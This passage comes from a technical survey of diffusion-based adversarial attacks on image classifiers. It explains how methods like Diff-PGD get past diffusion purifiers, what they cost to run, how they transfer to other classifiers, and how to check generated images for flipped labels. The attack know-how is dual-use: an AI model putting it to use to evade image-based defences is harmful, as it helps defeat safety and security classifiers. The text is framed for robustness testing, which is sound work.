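The printed algorithm probably makes this worse. It keeps running after a success, and each later success replaces the saved image, so the attacker gets the image from the last successful run, whose starting noise has been revised the most. Stopping at the first success saves time and should give better images.

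Dai and colleagues recommend few repetitions because guidance during denoising already succeeds often. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence of that success. They describe their AdvDiff baseline as making one pass without revising the starting noise, yet at least 97.1% of its images in the 200-step tests received the adversarial label. For an undefended classifier, it makes sense to skip the revision and draw new random noise when an attempt fails. Revising the noise might be justified against a classifier that resists many fresh attempts, but a direct comparison is needed to establish that.

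### Cost in gradient calls

Each guided step needs one gradient call, which is a forward and a backward pass through the classifier and, for a latent model, the decoder. The table uses AdvDiff's 200 denoising steps for ImageNet. The five-run rows include one more gradient call per run for revising the starting noise.

| Attack | Denoising steps | Gradient calls |
|---|---|---|
| One run, all steps guided | 200 | 200 |
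| One run, last fifth guided | 200 | 40 |
| Five runs, all steps guided | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| Five runs, last fifth guided | 1,000 | 205 |

In a single run, the shorter window cuts gradient calls by 80% but running time by less, because the denoising network still runs at every step. Suppose a noise prediction and a forward pass through the decoder and classifier each take one unit of time, and a backward pass takes two. Classifier-free guidance uses two noise predictions per step, so a step takes two units without the classifier's gradient and five with it. Guiding all 200 steps then takes 1,000 units, while guiding only the last 40 takes 520, about half as long.

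The saving in computation is larger if the classifier receives the predicted clean image and the gradient passes back through the denoising network. Backpropagating through both noise predictions adds four units to each guided step, so the totals become 1,800 and 680. Stopping at the first successful run can save even more computation. If 97% of single runs succeed, the average image needs about 1.03 runs instead of five, or roughly 41 gradient calls with the shorter window.

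## Diff-PGD, which puts denoising inside the attack loop

When AdvDiff revises the starting noise, it leaves out the sampler's derivative. Diff-PGD can keep this derivative because it runs only two or three denoising steps. These are enough to reach a clean image because the run starts from a real photograph with a little noise added. Xue, Araujo and colleagues presented the attack at NeurIPS 2023 in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*.

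### SDEdit

The short run is an existing image-editing method, which Meng, He and colleagues (2021) introduced in *SDEdit* to turn rough paintings into realistic pictures. It adds Gaussian noise to the painting, up to an intermediate level, and then denoises it with a diffusion model. The noise hides unnatural details, such as the hard edges of brush strokes, but leaves the layout visible. More noise makes the result look more realistic but less like the painting. For reasonable paintings, they recommend going 30% to 60% of the way to pure noise. They also prove that the distance between the input and the result has an upper limit, and that this limit grows with the amount of noise.

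SDEdit tends to remove PGD perturbations because they are unnatural details. DiffPure, the defence from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), relies on this. Diff-PGD includes the same cleaning step in the attack, so it searches for perturbations that still fool the classifier after cleaning.

### The update

Let $x$ be the original photograph, $y$ its true label and $x^i$ the perturbed image after $i$ iterations. Each iteration has four parts:

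1. Add fresh noise to $x^i$, up to the level that lies $K$ denoising steps from the end.
2. Denoise for $K$ steps with the unmodified diffusion model. Call the result $S(x^i)$.
3. Give $S(x^i)$ to the target classifier and compute the gradient of its loss $\ell$ with respect to $x^i$, back through all $K$ steps.
4. Take a PGD step on $x^i$ and project it back to within $\epsilon$ of the photograph.

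As a formula,

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^i}\,\ell\big(f(S(x^i)),\,y\big)\right)\right)$$

Replacing $S(x^i)$ with $x^i$ gives ordinary PGD. In Diff-PGD, the classifier's gradient passes through the denoising chain, but the attack adds nothing to the chain. AdvDiff instead shifts the image between denoising steps.

Later papers obscure this difference. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, group Diff-PGD with AdvDiffuser as attacks that perturb the image during denoising. This is true of AdvDiffuser, but Diff-PGD perturbs the image before noise is added. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, describe Diff-PGD as a bounded perturbation followed by diffusion-based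 translation of the image. If someone implemented that description literally, by running PGD and then denoising once, the denoising would remove much of the attack's effect.

The formula above is untargeted, and the diffusion model is unconditional, so it receives no label.

### The perturbed image and its denoised version

After $n$ iterations, the attacker has two images to choose from. The perturbed image $x^n$ stays within $\epsilon$ of the photograph because every iteration projects it back. The denoised version $S(x^n)$ looks more natural, and the attack optimises this kind of image to fool the classifier.

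The bound doesn't cover the denoised version, $S(x^n)$, because nothing projects it after the last denoising run, and SDEdit alters fine detail even in an unattacked photograph. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that $S(x^n)$ is "an attack at 16/255". A tester can check each image by measuring its largest pixel change, or clip the denoised version back to the bound. Clipping may undo the attack, so the clipped image then has to be tested on the classifier.

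Denoising also draws new noise on each run, so denoising $x^n$ twice gives two slightly different images, and the classifier may get only one of them wrong. The tester should save the exact image given to the classifier. As a control, it helps to run SDEdit on the unattacked photographs with the same settings and count the classifier's errors.

### The number of denoising steps

$K$ sets how much noise each iteration adds and removes. The larger $K$ is, the more of the photograph the diffusion model redraws. Because the model isn't conditioned on a label, a very large $K$ could change the object. Memory also limits $K$, since computing the exact gradient requires storing the activations from every denoising step.

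Xue and colleagues shorten the schedule with DDIM, usually to 50 steps, and use only the last few. The table lists the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image, on the 0 to 255 scale. These values are approximate and assume the standard DDPM schedule.

| Use | Denoising steps | Share of the full schedule | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer and purification tests | 2 of 50 | 4% | 18 |
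| Main tests | 3 of 50 | 6% | 26 |
| The purifier in the purification tests | 5 of 50 | 10% | 43 |
| Style and physical attacks | 2 of 10 | 20% | 92 |

The Diff-PGD paper reports that 10% to 30% of the schedule works well, but its main tests use less. Even then, the noise is larger than the perturbation, which can change a pixel value by at most 16, so a perturbation survives only if the denoiser treats it as part of the image.

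In the earlier Gaussian example, an ideal denoiser starting from the noise level used in the main tests would keep at least 96% of a change to the broad feature and at most 5% of a change to the faint pattern. The gradient components for the two shrink by the same factors, much as they do when an attack differentiates through the predicted clean image.

The sign function then undoes part of this filtering, so noise-like changes still build up in $x^n$. This is probably why Xue and colleagues found the perturbed image noisier than its denoised version.

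### Success rate and appearance

The main tests attacked ResNet-50 with $\epsilon = 16/255$, a step size of $2/255$ and ten iterations, using an unconditional diffusion model trained on ImageNet. On 250 ImageNet validation images, the success rate was high with more than five iterations, and the conference poster gives 100% with five. Five steps of $2/255$ can change a pixel value by at most $10/255$, so the attack didn't need the whole bound. The attack also fooled two vision transformers, ViT-base and BEiT-large, on at least 99.6% of images at both $8/255$ and $16/255$.

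Plain PGD does about as well against an undefended classifier, but one possible reason to use Diff-PGD is the appearance of its images. In Xue and colleagues' examples, the changes from PGD look like fine noise with little relation to the picture, while those in the denoised version are smoother and follow the objects.

They also surveyed 87 people, most of whom were unfamiliar with adversarial attacks. For each of ten photographs, respondents saw the original, a PGD version and a Diff-PGD version in random order, and marked every image they thought was realistic. They marked Diff-PGD's images as realistic more often than PGD's. However, ten photographs is a small sample. The two attacks also had the same nominal bound, but they may not have changed the images by the same amount if the survey used denoised versions.

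Diff-PGD did less well in an independent test. Jiang and colleagues added momentum to it, so that each update also follows earlier gradients, and attacked ResNet-50. Compared with the original photographs, the adversarial images scored 0.71 on SSIM and 0.29 on LPIPS, and Jiang and colleagues describe the perturbations as noticeable. The images scored 4.69 on NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's aesthetic quality, while the clean photographs scored 4.99 and every other attack in the comparison scored at least 4.85. Momentum may have made the changes more visible, and the comparison doesn't include PGD, but the results suggest that denoising inside the loop doesn't make a strong attack invisible.

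### Results after purification

The other reason to use Diff-PGD is to attack a classifier with a purifier in front of it. Xue and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 using two denoising steps, then purified the images with a separate five-step SDEdit run. The first row gives the success rate against ResNet-50 behind this purifier. The other rows give the success rates of the same images against classifiers the attack had no access to.

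| Classifier behind the purifier | PGD | Diff-PGD, perturbed image | Diff-PGD, denoised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| WideResNet-101 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The perturbed image $x^n$ is better than the denoised version $S(x^n)$ at fooling ResNet-50. That makes sense because the attack optimizes $x^n$ to work after one round of denoising, whereas the purifier denoises $S(x^n)$ a second time.

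Xue and colleagues argue that purification removes PGD's perturbations because they lie outside the distribution of natural images, while Diff-PGD's survive because they lie inside it. However, Diff-PGD also optimizes its perturbations against SDEdit at every iteration and PGD does not, which may account for some of the difference. Giving the purifier five steps instead of two makes the test somewhat harder, but it is still the same kind of purifier.

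Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* and got similar results, with success rates of 35.1% for PGD and 93.4% for Diff-PGD. At a bound of $8/255$, the rates were 19.6% and 69.4%. The researchers attribute Diff-PGD's higher rates to its access to both the classifier and the purifier.

In Lei and colleagues' rerun, Diff-PGD's advantage over PGD on ResNet-101 came entirely from surviving purification. Without a purifier, images made against ResNet-50 succeeded on ResNet-101 84.3% of the time for PGD and 84.1% for Diff-PGD. With the purifier, the rates were 14.3% and 33.7%. The original paper reports that Diff-PGD also transfers better than PGD without a purifier, but Lei and colleagues found this clearly only for some classifiers, such as ResNet-18, where Diff-PGD succeeded 77.5% of the time and PGD 71.4%.

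An attack may not need a denoiser to survive purification. Lei and colleagues' own attack, ScorePGD, adds noise to the image and lowers the true label's probability according to Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier. With the bound at $16/255$, it fooled ResNet-101 with a purifier on 64.6% of images, nearly twice Diff-PGD's rate. Ten iterations took about 0.4 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for Diff-PGD. But ScorePGD fooled ResNet-50 without a purifier only 66.4% of the time, because it never uses ResNet-50's gradient.

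A tester can read the 0.88 as the result of an attack designed for the defence. This is the right kind of attack for a system that includes a diffusion purifier, since an informed attacker would also plan for the purifier, but the number is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform without one. The tables also omit results for purified photographs with no attack, which would show how many of the errors come from purification itself.

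### Replacing the chain's derivative with a constant

Most of the computation for Diff-PGD's exact gradient goes into $J_S$, here the matrix of derivatives of the denoised image with respect to the perturbed one.

The faster version of the attack replaces $J_S$ with a constant $c$. It computes the gradient at the denoised image and applies it directly to the perturbed one. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so any positive $c$ gives the same update.

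| Version | Denoising steps | Memory | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 2 | 18 GB | 8 |
| Constant | 2 | 4 GB | 4 |
| Exact gradient | 3 | 20 GB | 10 |
| Constant | 3 | 4 GB | 5 |

The shortcut halves the time and cuts memory use by at least three quarters. With ten iterations, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images at a bound of $16/255$ and 98.8% at $8/255$. With 15 iterations, the attack fooled it on all of them.

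AdvDiff leaves out the same kind of derivative when it revises the starting noise, but the approximation is much more reasonable in Diff-PGD. After only a few steps from low noise, the output still closely resembles the input, so most broad changes pass through nearly unchanged. The approximation is poor for faint patterns, which the denoiser mostly erases. A constant derivative doesn't account for this, so the attack may use up part of its bound on changes that the denoiser will remove.

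That could matter for a purified or unfamiliar classifier, and Xue and colleagues do not report testing the shortcut on either. Jiang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from an attack that changes the starting latent of a photograph. With ResNet-50 as the target, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images with either a constant or an exact gradient. On other classifiers, its success rate averaged 75.3% with the constant gradient and 88.0% with the exact one. The constant version also ran 50 denoising steps instead of ten, so the gradient may not account for the whole difference.

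The constant is a sensible default for testing a single undefended classifier. A tester who needs the exact gradient but lacks the memory to compute it the usual way can use gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the network's activations and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This saves memory but takes longer.

### Attacking part of a photograph

The masked version, Diff-rPGD, uses a mask $M$ that is 1 where the attack may act and 0 elsewhere, the reverse of the mask in the blending formula given earlier. After each denoising step, Xue and colleagues apply the same kind of blend, with the current perturbed image as the reference. The classifier then receives the denoised region inside the original photograph,

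$$M\odot S(x^i) + (1-M)\odot x$$

and the attack multiplies the PGD step by $M$. The tests used a square with sides 40% as long as the image's, or 16% of its area. In the published examples, the region blends in better than one attacked with ordinary PGD.

For a style attack, the tester first applies the style of another picture to the region, without using the classifier, and then runs Diff-rPGD on the result. For a physical attack, the tester drops the distance bound and optimises a printable patch across random positions, sizes, backgrounds and lighting.

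### Editing a photograph or generating a new image

Diff-PGD suits a test with given photographs and a stated bound. The tester can first confirm that the classifier labels each photograph correctly, then attack the photograph and compare the resulting $x^n$ with PGD's image at the same $\epsilon$. If the bound is small, the true label is hardly in doubt. AdvDiffuser's reference-image mode also starts from a photograph, but it does not similarly limit how much each pixel value can change.

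Guided generation is better for finding unfamiliar failures or when there is no source photograph. Collins and colleagues argue that editing restricts an attack because the result must stay close to its source, and they partly blame this for DiffAttack's weaker transfer. NatADiff can use any image that fools the classifier, but a person then has to check the image's true label.

The two approaches become more alike as the noise in SDEdit increases. When it starts from pure noise, SDEdit ignores the photograph and is ordinary generation. *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) describes an attack between these extremes that uses only whether the classifier's answer was wrong. It repeatedly noises and denoises a photograph, starting at 30% of the schedule and going down to 20% by default. More noise makes it easier to find an image that changes the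 answer but preserves less of the photograph. At 20%, the noise is already several times larger than in Diff-PGD's main tests, so a tester working in this range should check the labels as carefully as for a generated image.

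## Checking that a generated image counts as an adversarial example

A photograph in a test set comes with a label that somebody has checked. A generated image comes only with the label that the tester requested, and the generator may have drawn something else. The raw success rate can therefore include flipped labels and images that show nothing recognisable. Three questions help to identify them:

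1. Did the classifier give the label that the attack was aiming for?
2. Does a person still see the true label?
3. Does the image look like the generator's ordinary output?

A script can answer the first question for every image, so people only need to look at the images that pass.

### The classifier's answer

An untargeted success rate includes the generator's own mistakes, because any label other than the requested one counts as a success. If the tester requests "crane", meaning the bird, and the generator draws the machine, the classifier's correct answer counts as an error even without guidance.

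*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem for edited photographs. Its definition requires that the classifier labelled the original photograph correctly and that the original has exactly one correct label. Otherwise, an attacker could succeed by leaving the photograph unchanged, or by changing the classifier's output from one correct label to another.

A definition of adversarial examples that requires an original image excludes images generated from scratch, but an unguided image generated from the same noise can serve as the original. With DDPM, the tester has to reuse the noise added at every step as well as the starting noise.

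### AdvDiff's user study

Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for flipped labels among MNIST images generated by AdvDiff and by Song and colleagues' GAN attack. Each attack had five images of each digit, which gives 50 images and 1,000 judgements per attack. People marked a flipped label in 102 of the judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of those for the GAN attack.

Suppose all the judged images had fooled the classifier. If $S$ is the raw success rate and $r$ is the share of successful images that people reject, the adjusted success rate is $S(1-r)$. With the raw rates against LeNet-5, this gives

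$$\text{AdvDiff: } 0.942\times(1-0.102)\approx 0.85, \qquad \text{GAN attack: } 0.885\times(1-0.425)\approx 0.51$$

The raw rates differ by only 6 points, but the adjusted rates differ by 34.

Dai and colleagues don't say which classifier the attacks targeted or whether all the judged images had fooled it. If the images were a random sample that included failed attacks, the flips would probably all be among the successes, since a good classifier gives a flipped image the adversarial label. Subtracting the flips from the raw rates would then leave 84% for AdvDiff and 46% for the GAN attack, so AdvDiff's result hardly depends on whether the sample included failed attacks.

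The small number of images matters more. Twenty people who look at the same picture often agree, so their judgements contain much less information than judgements of 20 different pictures. In the extreme case where everyone agreed about every image, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points for AdvDiff's flip rate and 14 for the GAN attack's. The GAN attack would still be clearly worse, but AdvDiff's adjusted rate could be from about 77% to 92%.

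The GAN attack also did much worse here than in Song and colleagues' tests, where annotators confirmed the intended digit for almost nine in ten images. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues used majority votes, which can hide a lot of disagreement. Another is that Dai and colleagues' description of GAN attacks omits the term that Song and colleagues added to preserve the true label. If Dai and colleagues' code omits it too, more label flips are to be expected. The 51% is therefore weak evidence about GAN attacks in general.

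Collins and colleagues compare NatADiff's flip rate of 9% with AdvDiff's 10%, but 2 of NatADiff's 9 percentage points come from answers of "neither", and the two studies used very different images. If people accept 91% of NatADiff's successful images, its success rate against ResNet-50 with random labels falls from 96.9% to about 88%. This estimate applies only to the easily recognised classes in their study.

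### Asking people for labels

Asking people to find flipped labels tells them what the tester suspects. A more neutral test is to show them the image without the requested label and have them choose from four answers in random order: the true class, the adversarial class, both, or neither. For an untargeted attack, people who choose "neither" should be able to write what they see, because the image may belong to a third class.

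Many ImageNet classes, especially the dog breeds, are hard for untrained people to recognize. To cover these classes, a tester needs trained annotators or example photographs of both classes next to each image.

Adding images usually helps more than adding annotators per image. With 200 images and a true flip rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Three annotators per image are usually enough for a majority vote. The set should also include unguided images, because annotators will reject some of those too, and the rejection rate for unguided images measures how many problems come from the generator or the annotators.

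Careless answers are common in online studies. Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people and could use the answers of 346. They excluded 104 people because of a colour-vision test. All 104 had said they weren't colour-blind, and some of them probably weren't paying attention. The researchers also included six attention checks, which were obviously altered pictures and pictures with written instructions, and excluded anyone who failed at least two. For a label study, ordinary photographs of the adversarial class would work well as attention checks, since everyone should label them correctly.

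### Whether the image looks like ordinary output

A mushroom covered in coloured speckles is still a mushroom, so it passes the label check. The remaining check is whether people can tell that someone has tampered with the picture. Generated images should be compared with unguided images from the same generator, because even these can look odd next to photographs. Fazlija and colleagues make the same argument about edited images, which they compare with their source images instead of with an ideal of photographic realism.

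Their study is much larger than the others. They tested three attacks that change colours and three based on diffusion: DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP. AdvPP samples from a product of two distributions, one that favours the adversarial label and one that keeps the image close to the original in meaning. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2).

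People noticed the changes from every attack. AdvPP had the best average rating of the attacks, at −0.52, compared with −1.16 for ACA and −1.39 for DiffAttack. The real photographs shown alongside the attacked images averaged between 0.59 and 1.00. But AdvPP fooled the classifier least often, succeeding with only 8.1% of the photographs.

Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test instead of an ordinary significance test. An ordinary test may find no difference between two averages because the images look alike or because the study was too small. The equivalence test has to reject two possibilities: that real photographs score more than 0.2 points above attacked ones, and that they score more than 0.2 points below. It did not reject the first for any of the six attacks. Failing the test doesn't prove there is a difference, but the gaps here were between 1.1 and 2.7 points, far beyond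 the margin.

Ratings should be compared only within one study, because people rate real photographs differently depending on which other images they see. Ratings of real photographs fell from about 1.0 in most of the experiments to 0.59 when people saw them alongside AdvPP's images, presumably because the subtle changes in those images made people suspicious of all the images. That drop is about twice the margin of 0.2.

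These results don't directly apply to AdvDiff. All six attacks edited photographs, and the target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which probably forced larger changes than an undefended classifier would. Participants also rated modification rather than class, so we don't know how often the attacks changed the class people saw. This matters most for ACA, whose images only vaguely resembled the originals. Still, the study is good evidence that testers shouldn't rely on a paper's claim that its attack makes invisible changes.

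### What FID and Inception Score miss

FID, Inception Score, precision and recall don't use the requested label. If an attack turned every mushroom into a perfect umbrella and every umbrella into a perfect mushroom, all four would stay the same. They therefore can't answer the second question, though they can help with the third.

FID is also biased upward when there are few images. Even if two sets come from the same distribution, their averages will differ by chance. The expected squared distance between the average feature vector of $n$ images and the true mean is $\mathrm{Tr}(C)/n$, where $C$ is the covariance of the features, and FID includes this error. The covariance estimate adds more bias. Inception-v3's features have 2,048 dimensions, so a sample of 1,300 images, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, has no variation in at least 749 directions.

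This can produce absurd rankings. In Collins and colleagues' results, unattacked photographs had an FID of 58.0 to the ImageNet validation set, while generated images attacked with AdvDiff's guidance had a better score of 48.9. Attacked images are unlikely to be more realistic than photographs. The difference may come largely from the sample sizes, since the photographs come from a standard set that usually has 1,000 images and there were 2,000 attacked images.

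The same problem affects one of Fazlija and colleagues' conclusions. They calculated a Fréchet distance like FID, but with features from a newer network, DINOv2, and found that it ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to the one people gave. But they scored only the successful images, and the number of successful images varied more than tenfold between attacks. The counts below follow from the published success rates on 2,966 photographs.

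| Attack | Successful images | Fréchet distance | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (colour) | 2,735 | 147 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | −1.16 |
| cAdv (colour) | 914 | 548 | −1.67 |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 421 | 1,329 | −1.06 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | −0.52 |

Except for cAdv, the distance rises as the number of images falls. AdvPP may have the worst distance mainly because it had the fewest images. Scoring 241 random images from each attack would be a fairer test of whether the measure differs from human judgment. For the same reason, a tester should compare equal numbers of guided and unguided images, and preferably the same number of photographs.

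Inception Score has a different weakness, which is that it falls when an attack makes Inception-v3 less confident. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)\right)$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is Inception-v3's probability for class $c$ given image $x$, and $p(c)$ is the average over all the images. If the images cover 1,000 classes equally and the network is certain about each one, the score is 1,000. If it instead splits every image evenly between two classes, such as "mushroom" and "umbrella", and the classes stay balanced overall, the score halves to 500.

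Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their Inception Scores depend heavily on whether the attack also fools other classifiers. Targeted AdvDiff fooled Inception-v3 with 14.9% of its images, and its Inception Score was 11% lower than without an attack. For the untargeted version, the figures were 42.7% and 43%. But AdvDiffuser fooled Inception-v3 with only 20.0% of its images, and its score fell by 46%, so fooling the network can't fully explain the lower scores. The score would also stay high if the network made confident errors spread over many classes.

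### Precision and measures that need a reference

Precision can miss changes that are obvious to people. NCF had a precision of 0.999 in Fazlija and colleagues' tests, yet people rated its images as the most modified. Precision is more useful for finding flips if the tester compares the generated mushrooms only with real mushrooms, because a perfect picture of an umbrella should then lower the attack's precision.

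LPIPS and SSIM scores mean little unless the tester states the reference image. Neither Dai and colleagues' paper nor its supplement gives the reference for AdvDiff's LPIPS of 0.03. It was most likely an unguided image from the same starting noise, because the supplement shows the changes that each attack made to an image of a mushroom, which would require such a reference.

Even then, "the same starting noise" is ambiguous because AdvDiff can revise that noise between runs. Only a comparison with the original noise would include the effect of the revision. Without a statement of which noise was used, the 0.03 is weak evidence that AdvDiff's labels stayed correct.

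Even if the reference were clearly stated, these measures wouldn't replace human raters. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an image with its original. The best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings, and the correlation was near zero for AdvPP and ACA.

Dai and colleagues also report two measures that need no reference. BRISQUE looks for unnatural statistics in an image's pixels, and TReS is a network that predicts how people would rate the image's quality. A sharp picture of the wrong object can score very well on TReS. The BigGAN attack, for example, scored 80.3, close to AdvDiff's 82.1 and better than untargeted AdvDiff's 76.8, even though Dai and colleagues found frequent flips in its images.

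### Using another model as the judge

Labelling thousands of images by hand takes time, so a tester might use a second classifier instead. If it outputs the true label, that is fairly good evidence that the image still shows the true class. If it outputs the adversarial label, the image may actually show the adversarial class, or the attack may have fooled the second classifier too. Discarding every image that doesn't get the true label would remove the attack's most effective images along with its failures.

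NatADiff's results suggest how large this error could be. With ResNet-50 as the target, ViT-H mislabelled 36.8% of the images made with random adversarial labels and 45.3% of those made with similar ones. People rejected only 9% in Collins and colleagues' study. The image sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but ViT-H would probably have rejected many valid adversarial examples. It also mislabelled 10.9% of ordinary photographs. NatADiff is a particularly hard case because it is designed to include features of the wrong class.

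The judge should differ from the target classifier in architecture and training data, and the attack must not have used it. For example, Song and colleagues' auxiliary classifier would be a poor judge of their images because the attack searched for images that this classifier labelled correctly.

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, is more flexible because its answer can include both objects. Fazlija and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of realism. Judging 2,966 images cost about $5, compared with £215 for a human study of one attack. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of real photographs. It gave negative ratings to about 89% of DiffAttack's images and 61% of ACA's, but only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot. GPT-4o is an old model now, and this test did not measure how well it recognises flipped labels, so a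 tester would have to check any newer model against human answers.

A judge is most practical for reducing the number of images that people have to check. The tester accepts the images that the judge assigns the true label and sends the rest to annotators. People should also check a random sample of the accepted images, because the judge may overlook a second object or rely on the background.

### What to report

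The example below shows what a report should include for one setting of an attack. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Targeted, with random adversarial labels |
| Sample | 1,000 images, one attempt each |
| Guidance | Strength 1, gradient divided by its length, last 40 of 200 DDIM steps |
| Unguided baseline | 60 wrong labels, 1 of them the adversarial label |
| Raw success | 930 images |
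| Human check | 200 of the 930, chosen at random |
| Rejected images | 12 flipped, 4 showing both classes, 8 unrecognisable |
| Adjusted success | $0.930 \times 176/200 \approx 82\%$, with a margin of about 4 points |

The report should also name the generator and the target classifier, and state how many images were used to compute each quality measure. For the human check, it should give the exact question, how many people took part and how many of them the tester excluded. Fazlija and colleagues also recommend reporting participants' pay, demographics and time spent.

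A success rate has to include rejected images in its total. Collins and colleagues point out that an attacker could look through the images and throw out the flipped ones. That makes flips a minor inconvenience for an attacker who needs only one good image. But if a tester replaces rejected images with new ones and still reports a success rate out of 1,000, the rate will overstate how often the attack works.

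## Success on unseen classifiers, against defences and on LiDAR data

The guided attacks described so far use the gradient of the target classifier. A real attacker often can't get this gradient, because a company can keep the classifier's weights secret or add a defence the attacker doesn't know about. A tester can simulate this by making images to fool one classifier and trying them on another.

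### AdvDiff's transfer from ResNet-50

Dai and colleagues made adversarial images against ResNet-50 and tested them on twelve other ImageNet classifiers. The table shows success rates on six of them. ViT-B and DeiT-B are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

| Classifier | AdvDiff, targeted | AdvDiff, untargeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 20.5% | 52.0% | 32.5% |
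| Inception v3 | 14.9% | 42.7% | 38.6% |
| VGG-19 | 16.8% | 58.5% | 48.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.8% | 60.9% | 43.8% |
| ViT-B | 17.8% | 36.0% | 9.3% |
| DeiT-B | 17.6% | 58.5% | 8.9% |

Averaged over eleven of the classifiers, the success rate was 20% for targeted AdvDiff, 52% for untargeted AdvDiff and 32% for AutoAttack. These averages exclude BEiT, a transformer, because DiffAttack's rate on it is 78.0% in the paper but 38.6% in the supplement. Targeted AdvDiff did worse than ordinary bounded perturbations on every convolutional network but better on the transformers ViT-B and DeiT-B.

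The error rates for unguided images are missing, but the other attacks give a rough upper limit. AutoAttack started from the same generator's images, and an attack is unlikely to make an unfamiliar classifier more accurate. ViT-B therefore probably mislabelled at most about 9% of the unguided images, so targeted AdvDiff probably added at least 8 percentage points. On Inception v3, targeted AdvDiff's error rate of 14.9% is the lowest of any attack in the comparison, so it may have added almost nothing.

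### Why untargeted images transfer better

Dai and colleagues attribute the weak transfer of targeted images to differences between the classifiers' decision boundaries. They also suggest that rival attacks transfer slightly better because those attacks use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which nearly all classifiers share. That can't be the reason, because targeted AdvDiff also uses a cross-entropy gradient, computed for the adversarial label.

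The direction of the push is a more likely cause. A push toward "umbrella" can succeed by adding a faint pattern that raises ResNet-50's score for umbrellas but has little effect on Inception v3. Pushing an image away from "mushroom" weakens the features ResNet-50 uses to recognise mushrooms, and other classifiers trained on the same photographs probably use many of them too. Any wrong answer also counts as a success when the push is away from the correct label.

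The untargeted version also changes the picture more, with an LPIPS of 0.14 compared with 0.03 for the targeted version, and an FID of 22.8 compared with 16.2. Its gradient stays strong after ResNet-50 has given a wrong answer, while the targeted gradient fades. Some of the extra transfer may come from these larger changes. A tester could check this by raising the targeted version's strength until both versions change the images equally, then comparing their transfer. People would also have to check both sets for images whose true label had changed.

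### Conflicting results for the same attacks

Huang and Tang ran several of the same attacks when they tested ScoreAdv, and they often measured transfer rates from ResNet-50 more than twice as high.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Measured by | Inception v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, targeted | Dai and colleagues | 14.9% | 17.8% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | Dai and colleagues | 42.7% | 36.0% |
| AdvDiff | Huang and Tang | 47.2% | 40.4% |
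| AdvDiffuser | Dai and colleagues | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | Huang and Tang | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| DiffAttack | Dai and colleagues | 43.9% | 17.4% |
| DiffAttack | Huang and Tang | 42.1% | 35.9% |
| ScoreAdv | Huang and Tang | 46.7% | 40.1% |

Whether the attack was targeted could explain most of the gap for AdvDiff. Huang and Tang present their table as a test of targeted attacks, but their AdvDiff figures are close to those of the untargeted version, so they may have run that version instead.

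Dai and colleagues describe AdvDiffuser as untargeted, and its rates still doubled, so targeting can't explain those results. Their code is a likely cause, because they wrote their own version of the attack and it was also weaker than the original in other tests. But they used the official code for DiffAttack, and the two papers' rates for that attack are nearly the same on Inception v3 but differ by a factor of two on ViT-B.

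The images probably matter too. Dai and colleagues attacked images generated by a latent diffusion model, while Huang and Tang used 1,000 validation photographs. Classifier-free guidance tends to produce very typical examples of a class, which an unseen classifier may be less likely to misclassify. The two ViT-B networks may also have had different weights.

The reported results for NatADiff conflict even more. Collins and colleagues report average transfer success above 50% from ResNet-50, whereas Huang and Tang list 18.7% on Inception v3 and 6.6% on ViT-B. The 6.6% is about what Collins and colleagues measured for ordinary, unattacked photographs.

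These numbers therefore don't establish a general transfer rate for AdvDiff. On ViT-B, though, both papers found that AdvDiff beat a bounded-perturbation attack by 27 points. One compared untargeted AdvDiff with AutoAttack, and the other compared AdvDiff with PGD.

ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff is less certain. For images generated against ResNet-50, ScoreAdv's success rate on nine other classifiers averaged 51.2% and AdvDiff's 49.7%, a negligible difference with 1,000 images. For those generated against VGG-19, ScoreAdv led by 7.2 points, but the lead shrinks to 2.7 points without two MLP-Mixers, networks that use neither convolution nor attention.

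ScoreAdv's transfer rate on face recognition looks suspiciously high. On one face dataset, images it made against one recognition model, IR152, fooled another, MobileFace, 97.5% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the best competing attack. One would expect a gap this large if many of the images had actually come to look like the target person.

### Defences built for small perturbations

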